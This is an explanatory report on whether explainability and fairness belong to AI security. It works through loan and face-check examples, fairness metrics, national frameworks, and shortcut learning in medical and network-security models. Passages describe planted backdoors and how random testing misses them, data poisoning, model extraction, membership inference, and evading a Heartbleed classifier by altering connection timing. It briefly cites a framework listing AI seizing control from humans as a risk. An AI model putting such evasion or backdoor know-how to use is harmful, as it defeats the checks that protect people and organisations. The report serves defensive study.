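# Transparency, explainability and fairness as security properties of AI systems

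## What do transparency, explainability, fairness and security mean for an AI system?

Transparency, explainability, fairness and security are properties that regulators, standards bodies and buyers look for in artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Most of these systems use machine learning. A developer runs a training procedure over past examples to set the numbers, called parameters, that make up the model, rather than writing a decision rule by hand. For example, a bank might train a model on ten years of loans and use it to score new applicants. Security assessors usually ask whether somebody could attack such a system. Applicants and regulators tend to ask what data went into the model, why it turned down a particular person, and whether it works equally well for different groups of people. Specialists disagree about how far a security assessment should cover these questions. Engineers,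 lawyers and standards committees also use the same words in different senses, so the terms need defining first.

### Security, threat models and assurance

The three classic aims of information security are confidentiality, integrity and availability. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), takes its definitions from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see information, including personal and proprietary information. Integrity means guarding information against improper change or destruction, and availability means that people can reliably get and use it when they need to. For the bank, confidentiality covers the old loan records and the model's parameters, integrity covers the training data and the scores, and availability means that branch staff can get a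 score while the customer is still at the desk. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary risk management framework of January 2023, applies the same aims to AI and calls a system secure if it can maintain all three through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use.

Assessors begin with a threat model because nobody can defend a system against everyone at once. The model describes who might attack the system, what they know, what they can do and what they want. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by NIST, provides the standard vocabulary. It sorts attackers' goals into breaking availability, violating integrity and compromising privacy. It uses "privacy" instead of "confidentiality" because researchers in the field use the word for leaks about both the model and the people in its training data. The taxonomy also covers what an attacker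 may be able to do: insert or alter training examples, choose their labels, change the model's parameters, alter the inputs to the finished model, modify the source code, or send queries and read the answers.

Different attackers of the bank have different items from that list. A fraudster who can slip records into the training set might try data poisoning, which means altering training data to change how the trained model behaves, or might plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as the name of an invented employer. A competitor with an ordinary customer account can only send queries, but that may be enough for model extraction, which means rebuilding the model, or a close copy, from its answers. One method is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which companies also use legitimately to make smaller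 versions of their own models. Limiting the number of queries would hinder the competitor but not the fraudster. Someone curious about a neighbour's finances might attempt membership inference, which means working out from the model's answers whether the neighbour's record was in the training data.

Security assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets its security requirements. NIST's glossary entry *Security Assurance* collects six definitions from the institute's publications. The closest is "grounds for justified confidence" that a security or privacy claim is met or will be met. A broader one requires correct functioning, enough protection against unintentional errors and enough resistance to deliberate penetration. Assessors often set out the grounds in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it. The bank might claim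 that no outsider with a customer account can tell whose records trained the model. Its evidence might be a series of tests in which membership inference attacks failed, and the argument would have to show that the testers had at least the abilities that the threat model gives the attacker.

### Transparency and explainability

Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system, such as its data, training, accuracy and known risks. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), an international standard, bases transparency on whether stakeholders receive relevant information, and it groups that information into levels. The system level covers the intended purposes, the uses that the provider rules out and the functional limitations. The model level covers the algorithm and the procedure for building the model, and the dataset level covers the data's origins and biases. A further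 level covers social and environmental context, including labour practices. Even if a bank disclosed all of this, an applicant it refused would still not know why.

Explainability is the ability to say, in terms a person can use, why a model gave a particular output. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025) ties the property to "a given human audience". The audience matters because an engineer hunting for a bug can use an explanation that would mean nothing to the applicant.

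Usage of these terms is not settled. The same ISO/IEC document notes "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as its umbrella term. NIST uses "transparency" for what happened in the system, "explainability" for how the system reached a decision, and "interpretability" for why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses "explanation" for nearly all of these. ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes process-based explanations, about how an organisation designed and governed its system, from outcome-based explanations, about one decision. The first kind corresponds roughly to transparency and the second to explainability.

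Some models, such as a short decision tree or a points table, are interpretable by design because a person can read their rules directly. A large neural network has too many parameters for reading them to be useful, so an analyst computes an explanation afterwards. ISO/IEC classifies such techniques as "post hoc methods", which may be local (explaining a single output) or global (explaining the model's behaviour in general). Unlike the rules of a readable model, a post hoc explanation is separate from the model it is derived from, so it may not match the model.

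Many language models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the answer. Readers easily take this text for an explanation, although the model generates it in the same way as the answer. Whatever method they use, analysts hope to find shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the test data but not in real use. In the bank's records, a shortcut might be a form code that only one very cautious branch used.

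### Three explanations of one refused loan

Suppose that the bank's model uses three features: income and debt, both in thousands of pounds, and years in the present job. It computes

score = income − 2 × debt + 0.1 × income × years

and the bank approves any applicant who scores 28 or more. An applicant with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and two years in the job scores 30 − 20 + 6 = 16, and the bank refuses the loan. Anyone can read this formula, so the model is interpretable by design, and that makes it easy to check what the post hoc methods produce.

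A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For this applicant, the rates are 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2 points per extra thousand pounds of income, −2 points per extra thousand of debt, and 0.1 × 30 = 3 points per extra year in the job. These rates hold only at this applicant's values. For someone with five years in the job, an extra thousand pounds of income would add 1.5 points. The rates also depend on the units, so 3 points per year in the job becomes 0.25 points per month. For an image model, an analyst can compute a gradient for every pixel and display the results as an image called a saliency map.

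SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, divides the gap between this score and a reference score among the features. Here the reference is an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 5 and five years in the job, who scores 40 − 10 + 20 = 50, so the gap is −34 points. The analyst starts from the reference applicant, swaps in the real applicant's values one at a time, notes how far the score moves at each swap, and averages over every order of swapping. Swapping debt always lowers the score by 10 points because its effect does not depend on the other features. Swapping income lowers it by 15 points if the reference's five years are still in place and by 12 if the real applicant's two years have replaced them, which averages to 13.5. Likewise, swapping years lowers it by 12 or 9 points, which averages to 10.5. The three reductions add up to 34. In practice, analysts average over many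 reference records rather than one and, when there are many features, approximate the average over orders.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Here, an income of 40, a debt of 4 or a sixth year in the job would on its own have brought the score to 28.

| Feature | Applicant | Reference | Gradient | SHAP share | Value that would win approval |
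|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£000) | 30 | 40 | +1.2 per £1,000 | −13.5 | 40 |
| Debt (£000) | 10 | 5 | −2 per £1,000 | −10 | 4 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | +3 per year | −10.5 | 6 |

The gradient is largest for years in the job, while SHAP ranks income first. Both are correct, because a gradient describes a tiny step away from the applicant, while SHAP describes the whole distance from a reference that somebody had to choose. Multiplying each gradient by the applicant's distance from the reference gives −12, −10 and −9. The total of −31 is three points short of the gap because the formula multiplies income by years, and each gradient accounts for a change in only one feature. Somebody also has to choose how to compare the counterfactuals, since the model doesn't determine whether £10,000 more income is a smaller change than four more years in a job.

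Gradients, SHAP and LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) are feature attribution methods, which explain an output by giving each input feature a share of it. LIME does this by fitting a simple model to the complex model's outputs for inputs near the one being explained.

### Fairness between groups

Fairness is the broadest of the four terms. The ICO looks for it in a system's dataset, design and outcomes, and in how staff use the system. NIST notes that a system with balanced predictions across demographic groups may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. The official wording on fairness may change. The online copy of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) carries a notice that the framework is being revised and that the White House, in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

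Group fairness is narrower and lends itself to measurement. It means equality of some statistic, such as an error rate, between groups of people. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, state the usual versions in formulas. Write Ŷ = 1 if the model approves an applicant, Y = 1 if the applicant would in fact repay, and A = 0 or 1 for the applicant's group. P stands for probability, and the upright bar means "given that". Demographic parity requires equal approval rates:

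P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

Equalised odds requires equal approval rates among those who would repay, and again among those who would not:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and for y = 1

A weaker condition, equal opportunity, keeps only the case y = 1. Now take 100 applicants from each group.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 32 |
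| Would default | 40 | 60 |
| Would default, and approved | 8 | 12 |
| Approved in all | 56 | 44 |

In each group, the bank approves 80% of the good borrowers (48 of 60 and 32 of 40) and 20% of the bad ones (8 of 40 and 12 of 60). This satisfies equalised odds but not demographic parity, because the groups' overall approval rates are 56% and 44%.

Let T be the approval rate among good borrowers, F the rate among bad ones, and p the share of good borrowers in a group. The group's overall approval rate is pT + (1 − p)F, or F + p(T − F). If T and F are the same for both groups, the overall rates differ by (T − F) times the difference in p, here 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The overall rates are equal only if the groups repay at the same rate, or if T equals F, in which case the model's decisions do not distinguish good borrowers from bad.

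The bank could force parity by using different cut-offs to approve 50 people in each group. It might then approve 45 good and 5 bad borrowers from group 0, and 35 good and 15 bad from group 1. Good borrowers would now have a 75% chance of approval in group 0 and 87.5% in group 1, so equalised odds would fail. Choosing between the measures means deciding what obligations the bank has to different people, which can't be settled by arithmetic. A lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so in practice it has to estimate equalised odds or measure them on a test set with known outcomes.

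The two kinds of error have their own names in systems that recognise people. Suppose the bank checks identity with software that computes a similarity score for a selfie and a passport photograph, and accepts the pair if the score passes a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the software accepts. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between pictures of the same person that it rejects. If the software accepts 10 of 10,000 mismatched pairs and rejects 20 of 1,000 genuine ones, the rates are 0.1% and 2%. A stricter threshold can lower the false match rate and raise the false non-match rate, but never the reverse. With Y = 1 for a genuine pair, equalised odds requires each rate to be the same for every group.

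### Levels of access

How much of this an outsider can check depends on their access to the system. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, while white-box access also includes the model's parameters and internal states. Vassilev and colleagues apply these terms to attackers and define white-box access somewhat more broadly, to include knowledge of the training data. They study white-box attackers mainly as a worst case, and regard black-box attacks as the most practical because they need only the interface open to ordinary users. "Grey-box" covers everything in between, such as an attacker who knows a model's architecture but not its parameters.

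The same terms apply to auditors. An auditor with white-box access to the loan model only needs to read the formula. An auditor who can only query the model, but receives a numerical score, can compute the SHAP shares and the counterfactuals. They can also estimate a gradient by querying the same applicant with an income of 31, which raises the score by 1.2, from 16 to 17.2. If the bank replies only "approved" or "refused", the auditor can find counterfactuals by trial and error but cannot recover the score. Fairness measures need records of many people with their group and, for equalised odds, their true outcome, which neither level of access supplies.

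*Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Toreini, Aitken et al., 2020) uses "auditability" for whatever lets third parties and regulators supervise, challenge or monitor a model. This does not always require access to the model's internals. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A bank could in principle use one to show that it scored every applicant with the same model, without revealing the model's parameters.

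## Should explainability and fairness count as part of security?

NIST's risk management framework lists explainability and fairness separately from security, as other characteristics of a trustworthy system. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, however, treats bias as a threat to all three security aims (confidentiality, integrity and availability), and China's cybersecurity standards committee puts poor explainability and bias in the same group of risks as tampering and adversarial attacks. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes guidance on software security, includes bias measurement in secure development but classes unfairness as a different kind of risk. The British government has said its AI Security Institute will not focus on bias. The classification determines which team tests for unequal treatment and whether a system can fail a security assessment for being opaque.

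### The case for including them

Security researchers were grouping these properties together ten years ago. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) surveyed known attacks on machine learning and the defences against them. Their goals for defenders include fairness, meaning the prevention of biased outputs, and accountability, meaning the ability to explain why a model produced a particular output. The same list includes two goals more familiar to security engineers: keeping a model accurate when real inputs differ from the training data, and limiting how much private data it exposes. They also added privacy to the three classic security aims of confidentiality, integrity and availability, so they considered the traditional list open to additions. Their threat model is narrower, though. They measure a system's security against the goals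 and capabilities of particular adversaries, and in the survey's introduction they name no adversary whom a fairness defence would stop.

China's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) went further and put the lack of explainability and fairness on an official list of risks. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) separates risks inherent in the technology from risks in its applications. Six of the inherent risks come from models and algorithms: poor explainability, bias and discrimination, weak robustness, theft and tampering, unreliable output, and adversarial attack. TC260 followed this framework with version 2.0 in September 2025.

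The committee includes explainability because operators of a deep learning system cannot easily predict its outputs or trace where they came from, so when something goes wrong they struggle to correct it quickly or establish who is accountable. It says bias comes from poor datasets and from designers who build in their own prejudices, intentionally or not. It recommends that developers explain a system's internal structure, reasoning logic and outputs, and adopt secure development standards that remove discriminatory tendencies as well as security flaws.

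Part of this apparent agreement may be verbal. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and the English text of the framework switches between them, with "safety" in the title and "safety and security risks" in one heading. The framework also covers a wide range of risks, including recommendation systems that narrow what people read, foreign export restrictions that disrupt the supply of chips, and the possibility that AI systems will one day try to seize control from humans. A reader who takes *anquan* to mean freedom from serious harm could accept every item without believing that bias is a security property in the threat-modelling sense. The framework also lists bias a second time, under ethical risks. It is therefore good evidence that a cybersecurity committee can take responsibility for bias, but much weaker evidence that bias is a matter of security.

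The German word *Sicherheit* has a similar double meaning, but the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has tied its argument to the three classic aims of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which makes the argument easier to test. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications*, by the BSI researchers Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel (2020), examines threats to the integrity of neural networks and similar systems, and covers interpretability and documentation to give a full view of that one aim. In July 2025, the BSI published a German-language white paper on bias by Jonas Ditz and Elmar Lichtmeß. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security published white paper on bias*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, the paper is for developers, providers and operators in every sector. It describes 11 types of bias and 13 techniques for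 reducing it, and presents bias as a cybersecurity risk to all three aims.

Attackers could threaten confidentiality by using an existing bias to extract sensitive data from a model, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen's summary of the paper. One plausible route is memorisation. Papernot and colleagues note that machine learning models have enough capacity to memorise parts of their training data. A model trained on only a few people from a small group may rely heavily on their particular records. An attacker trying to find out whether someone's record was in the training set might then succeed more often with members of that group.

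The BSI's other main example is biometric access control. CADE's *Germany’s cybersecurity agency warns of hidden dangers in biased AI systems*, a news item on the paper, describes a face recognition system that systematically misidentifies people from certain ethnic groups because of its training data. Such a system might let intruders in or keep legitimate users out. By the definitions given earlier, an intruder threatens confidentiality by reading the data in an account and integrity by changing it, and a customer locked out of their own account has lost availability.

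These examples support the claim that some bias is a security risk, but not that all bias is. Data extraction and false acceptance both involve an attacker who gains from the bias. A lockout needs no attacker, but it still defeats one of the three aims. According to datenschutz notizen, the white paper also discusses a hiring system that learned from data from a period when employers hired far more men than women. That system may treat women unjustly, and the employer may have to pay damages, but it is hard to see which of the three aims the injustice defeats.

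The BSI's organisation reflects a similar distinction. The agency set up a Centre of Excellence for Artificial Intelligence in 2019, and its public page *Artificial Intelligence* lists robustness, security, transparency, explainability, fairness and non-discrimination among the centre's responsibilities. The agency has therefore made one centre responsible for all of these properties while still treating them as different things.

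### Explanations and bias tests as security tools

OWASP offers security teams a reason to measure bias even if they do not consider it a security failure. *General controls*, part of OWASP's AI Exchange guide, separates risks to AI, such as attacks on a model, from risks by AI, such as threats to fairness and safety, and says an organisation's general AI programme should deal with both. (A control is a measure that reduces a risk.) When the organisation considers a new system, it should ask whether it can provide the required transparency about how the system works and sufficiently reduce unwanted bias against protected groups. OWASP concedes that one could call such a programme "out of scope for cybersecurity", but includes it because it prompts an organisation to get AI security under control.

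Bias measurement appears again in OWASP's advice on secure software development, which recommends continual automated testing of a model for discriminatory bias and for staleness, the loss of accuracy as real inputs drift away from the training data. This recommendation directly follows one for security tests that use poisoned data and malicious prompts. The guide also has separate controls for explainability and for bias testing.

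The bank from the previous section shows why a security team might want the measurement. Suppose the bank estimates each month what share of good borrowers it approves in each group. Both rates stay near 80% for a year, then the rate for group 1 drops to 60% after a routine retraining. Somebody may have poisoned the new training data, a branch may have mislabelled a batch of repayments, or the mix of applicants may have changed. The measurement can't distinguish between these causes, but it gives the investigator a date and a group to start from. If the bank has kept the old model, the investigator can compute SHAP shares for the same applicants under both versions and see which feature gained influence.

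However, this alarm has two large gaps. First, it misses attacks that leave the group rates alone. A backdoor that approves anyone who names a certain invented employer would hardly change those rates, since ordinary applicants never name that employer. Second, it detects only change. If the model treated group 1 badly from its first day, the bad rate is the baseline and doesn't trigger the alarm. An attacker may look for this kind of long-standing bias, so a team that regards bias only as a symptom of attack can overlook bias that makes an attack easier.

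### The case for keeping them apart

The British government has stated the opposite view most clearly. In February 2025, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. The institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse material, and would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech".

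Kyle justified the new focus by saying that it matched what the public expects of such a body, and that the AI capabilities most relevant to national security had clearly increased over the previous 18 months. He also said that other parts of his department were already dealing with bias, through its work on AI assurance and through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias and discrimination. The institute would also gain a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office.

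This is mainly an argument about priorities. An institute with a limited number of scientists has to choose what to test, and expertise in pathogens or malware doesn't transfer easily to measuring discrimination. The argument has some force, but the letter contains no estimate of how much effort had been going into work on bias, so readers can't judge how much effort the change would free up.

In his letter, Kyle drew on the International AI Safety Report of 2025 to warn that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people who misuse them, and he did not claim that security requires an adversary. His boundary for security therefore depends on how serious a risk is and whether it bears on national security or crime, and some cases of bias fall on both sides of it. If a bank's face check is worse at telling apart people from one ethnic group, and fraudsters exploit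 this, the same flaw causes both a bias problem and a fraud problem. Kyle did not say in the letter who would test for such flaws. He described the Fairness Innovation Challenge as supporting the development of remedies, which is a different job from testing models for exploitable weaknesses.

A milder form of separation treats the subjects as distinct but covers them together. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, has published a paper on putting trustworthy AI into practice that covers security, explainability and fairness. Two research officers from Cyberagentur, the German government's agency for innovation in cybersecurity, contributed to the security chapter. They argue that isolated measures cannot make a system trustworthy, because risks arise throughout its life and keep changing. This arrangement lets specialists stay within their fields, but it depends on someone considering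 the chapters together.

### Does a security property need an adversary?

Papernot and colleagues measure security against adversaries, so a strict reading of their approach would exclude bias that nobody introduced deliberately. But NIST's broader definition of security assurance also covers unintentional errors, and the standard definition of availability does not mention attackers. Under that definition, a power cut that takes a hospital's records offline is an availability failure, whatever caused the power cut.

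The same fault in a model can also be accidental or malicious. TC260 recognises this by putting training data that lacks diverse sources under the same heading as data that an attacker has poisoned. An assessor who examines only the finished model may not be able to tell whether the fault was deliberate.

Still, an adversary can change how much damage a given fault does. Papernot and colleagues describe experiments by Biggio and others on support vector machines, an older type of classifier. When an attacker flipped training labels at random, it took about 40% of the labels to degrade the classifier's performance. When the attacker started with the examples the classifier was most confident about, about 30% did comparable damage. The figures apply to small two-class problems and are weak evidence about today's models, but the reason for the difference is general: an attacker can choose where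 faults occur, while accidental faults are not targeted.

That choice also explains how an unplanned bias can become a vulnerability. Developers usually train and test a model for average performance on inputs like those in the training data. Papernot and colleagues point out that such a model can have high overall accuracy and still make serious errors on rare inputs, which an adversary may exploit. Data about people from a group with few records in the training data can be one such rare input.

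Take the bank's face check again. Let w be the share of comparisons that involve a given group, and f the false match rate within that group. The overall false match rate is then

w₀f₀ + w₁f₁

Suppose group 0 accounts for 98% of comparisons and has a false match rate of 0.1%, while group 1 accounts for 2% and has a rate of 2%. The overall rate is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 2% = 0.138%. A tester who looks only at this figure sees a system close to its target of 0.1%. But an impostor from group 1 who steals the passport of somebody else in group 1 has a 2% chance at the first attempt, more than 14 times the average. The weights describe how often ordinary customers use the system, and the impostor has no reason to respect them. (Later in the report, real measurements show how large such gaps can be.)

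A reasonable test is whether an attacker in the threat model could use the property, regardless of who created it. Security engineers already apply this reasoning to software when they count a programming mistake as a vulnerability before anybody has exploited it. The test gives different answers for different failures at the bank.

| Failure at the bank | Use to an attacker | Security aim affected |
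|---|---|---|
| The face check accepts impostors more often in group 1 | Choosing victims from group 1 | Confidentiality and integrity of their accounts |
| The face check rejects rightful customers more often in group 1 | None | Availability |
| The loan model refuses good borrowers more often in group 1 | None | None |
| Nobody can say why the loan model refused an applicant | More time before the bank finds a planted fault | None directly |

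Lockouts are hard to classify because they fail the test, since no attacker gains from them, yet they deprive people of access to their own accounts. It would be odd for a security team to investigate a crashed login server but ignore a face check that locks out one in ten customers from a particular group. A person refused a loan is in a different position, because the bank never owed them the money and they have lost no access they were entitled to. The refusal may still be unlawful discrimination, and it may matter far more to the borrower than a security breach would.

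Requiring an attack to defeat at least one of the three aims keeps the test from covering every embarrassing fact about an organisation. Someone who favours a wide definition could object that the threat model is a choice. A hostile government or a competitor might publicise the bank's unfair lending to damage its reputation, which would make every instance of bias useful to an attacker. But the same argument applies equally well to poor wages or a polluting head office.

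The test applies differently to explainability, which adds to the evidence for a security claim rather than to the list of things an attacker can violate. Suppose the bank owns two loan models that always give identical scores, one a short formula and the other a large neural network. An outsider who can only send queries can attack both in exactly the same ways. An assessor, however, can read the formula and confirm that it contains no backdoor. For the network, the assessor must rely on tests, which may never include the input that triggers a backdoor. TC260's worry about errors that nobody can trace fits this account, since it concerns how quickly operators can understand and correct a failure.

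For the same reason, an assessor shouldn't treat an explanation as a goal in itself. In a 2025 paper on the problems with post hoc explanations, the BSI, whose AI centre has explainability in its remit, questioned whether they can be used securely and reliably in assessment procedures. A developer could meet a bare requirement that a model be "explainable" by supplying SHAP shares from which the assessor would learn very little about security.

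### Dilution and failures without an owner

Even if bias sometimes counts as a security problem, it may be unwise to make security assessors responsible for all of it. A security test usually has a result that everybody can recognise, because the attacker either got in or did not. For a fairness test, somebody must first choose between measures such as demographic parity and equalised odds, and penetration testers have no special competence to make that choice. The test also requires records of people's ethnicity, age or disability, and someone then has to protect this sensitive data.

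A single overall grade could also let good marks for fairness offset bad ones for security. A bank manager who read that a system had scored 80% would not know whether it was slightly unfair or easy to break into.

Security requirements also involve value judgements. When a bank sets the threshold for its face check, it decides how much fraud to tolerate in order to reject fewer honest customers. Fairness differs mostly in that the law and the people affected have a stronger claim to make the decision. That is a reason not to leave the decision to security staff, but they can still measure the error rates.

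A narrow definition also has a drawback, which is clearest when two teams divide the work. At the bank, the fairness reviewer would probably compare how often the face check rejects genuine customers in each group, since those are the people who complain. The security tester would measure the overall false match rate and compare it with the target. Both checks are sensible, but neither team would calculate the false match rate for each group, the one figure that would reveal the 2%. Complaints are unlikely to reveal it either, because successful impostors do not complain and their victims probably don't know that the software is worse for people like them.

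Legal duties do not reliably fill such gaps. OWASP warns that organisations guided by legislation can have blind spots, because many rules cover harm to individuals and society but not to the business. Its example is the EU's AI Act, which does not cover the protection of company secrets. Similarly, if an organisation leaves bias to its lawyers, they may assess discrimination carefully but overlook fraud.

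An organisation can make someone responsible for the problem without redefining security. According to Digital Policy Alert, the BSI paper recommends that organisations name the people responsible for bias and keep checking for it throughout a model's life. OWASP wants an organisation's AI programme to assign responsibility for models, data and risk. Under either arrangement, someone could be held accountable for the missing figure. That person would need to see the threat model, however, because a bias specialist who has never considered impostors has little reason to look at false matches.

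Disclosure could make it matter less whether different people review fairness and security. *Bias und Halluzinationen von KI-Systemen* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service, draws on earlier BSI work on transparency. It says that users cannot reliably judge a system's fairness or reliability without knowing its limits and patterns of error. For a face check, the supplier could publish both error rates for each group. The fairness reviewer and the security tester would then use the same table, each checking a different error rate.

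## Which failures can an opaque model hide?

An assessor who cannot read a model's rules must judge it by its answers. The usual method is to keep some of the collected examples out of training and count how many the finished model gets right. A high score on this held-out data is good evidence that the model will do well on more data of the same kind. It is weaker evidence about real use, where the data may differ, and no evidence about inputs that nobody thought to include. OWASP notes that AI teams often neglect automated testing of their code because they mistake a model's performance for proof of correctness.

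A model can pass such a test while relying on a shortcut it learned by accident from a quirk in the training data, or while containing a backdoor that someone planted.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the bank replaces its loan formula with a large neural network and tests the network on 10,000 applications, drawn at random from those it receives. It finds no failures. Let p be the true share of applications on which the network fails. If the test applications are independent of one another, the chance of a clean result is

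(1 − p)^10,000

This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/10,000, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At any higher failure rate, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. The bank can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the network fails on at most about 3 in 10,000 applications. In general, n tests without a failure give a bound of about 3/n.

A bank that handles a million applications a year could still have 300 failures a year within that bound. To lower the bound to one in a million, it would need three million tests without a failure. The bank also has to be able to recognise failures, which it can't do for the applicants it refuses.

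More seriously, the bound holds only for applications drawn in the same way as the test set. It may not hold next year if the bank opens branches in another country, and it does not cover inputs that an attacker chooses. Suppose the network contains the invented-employer backdoor from earlier, and ordinary applicants name that employer once in a billion applications. The chance that 10,000 random tests include the name is about 1 in 100,000, and even ten million tests would have only a 1% chance of including it. The bank's claim about the failure rate would be true, but a fraudster who knew the name would succeed every time.

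### Shortcuts in medical models

The best-known shortcut dates from the mid-1990s, when researchers at several institutions trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could use the predictions to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a weight. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

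The project also tried a system that learns readable rules, and one of its rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. But the predictions were meant to help decide whom to admit, so following the rule might have meant sending asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

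Held-out data could not have revealed the problem, because the held-out patients had received the same care. Rating asthmatics as low-risk would have improved a model's score on that data, and more records from the same hospitals would have shown the same pattern.

The researchers knew several ways to repair the neural networks, such as retraining them without the asthma feature. They rejected the networks anyway because they could not tell what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women might also have received intensive treatment, leading the networks to learn that pregnancy was protective. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

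Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. The model adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus a few contributions from pairs of features:

risk = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + f₁₂(age, cancer) + …

A doctor can view each contribution as a graph. The model had again learned that asthma lowers risk, and it had learned the same about chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, since these patients may get earlier and more aggressive care. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later conference abstract, the 1990s network had probably learned similar patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based system had not produced rules about them.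 This claim does not come from inspecting the network, but it supports the decision to leave the network out of a clinical trial.

A second set of cases came from the COVID-19 pandemic, when many groups trained models to detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many of their training sets took the positive images from one source and the negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) examined what such models learn in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Janizek told the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington's computer science school, that such data lets a system learn to recognise datasets instead of disease. The system can use any difference between the two sources, such as the position of the patient or text printed on the image.

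Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that researchers built a model typical of dozens of published studies, made hundreds of variants, and tested them on thousands of X-rays. The models performed worse on new datasets, and the researchers then looked for shortcuts. In the preprint version of their paper, they concluded that most of such models' performance comes from shortcuts.

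Some of these shortcuts are hard to remove. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) showed that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness can act as shortcuts. Both depend on the machine and its settings, so a developer can't crop them out as they could a label.

The practical harm was probably small. Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts that could lead to misdiagnosis* reported evidence that several hospitals had installed one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, though perhaps only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent, since doctors usually relied on laboratory tests. But the underlying problem has outlasted the pandemic. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes shortcut learning as a problem that also affects other diseases and types of model,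 and that extra data does not necessarily solve.

### Shortcuts in network defences

A shortcut matters more directly to a security assessor when the model is itself a defence. In *AI/ML for Network Security*, Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022) re-examined published models, including several that detect attacks or classify network traffic. Their tool, Trustee, queries a model and fits a small decision tree to its answers as a readable stand-in for the model.

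One of the models, a neural network from 2017, distinguished traffic sent through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel, from other traffic. Its reported precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases the model catches) were at least 99.9%. Jacobs and colleagues found that a tree with only three decisions gave the same answer as the network on every test case. Each decision depended on a single byte near the start of the recording.

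Those bytes reflected how the traffic was recorded, not whether it used a VPN. The recordings of ordinary traffic all included an Ethernet header, a block of addressing information, while about 90% of the VPN recordings lacked one, so the same position in the file held different kinds of information. Byte 49, for example, was a protocol number in most VPN recordings and part of a hardware address in the others. On a working network, where one tool would record both kinds of traffic, this difference would disappear.

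Even so, the tree did not fully explain the network. When Jacobs and colleagues altered the three bytes, the network's accuracy did not change, because it could still use other shortcuts. Removing only those three suspicious bytes would therefore not have fixed the problem. Accuracy fell to about that of a coin toss only when the researchers scrambled the first 128 bytes.

Another case involved Heartbleed, an attack in which a message claims to be longer than it is and a vulnerable server pads its reply with data from its memory. A classifier trained on a popular public dataset detected all three Heartbleed examples in its test data. By the formula above, the miss rate could still be as high as 63%, since 0.37³ is about 0.05, and even that limit assumes the examples were independent.

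The attacker in this dataset had kept the connection open between messages, which gave the traffic unusual timing. Jacobs and colleagues generated 1,000 new attacks with the same software but closed the connection once the stolen data had arrived. The classifier missed all 1,000. An attacker could evade the classifier this way without knowing anything about machine learning, or even by accident.

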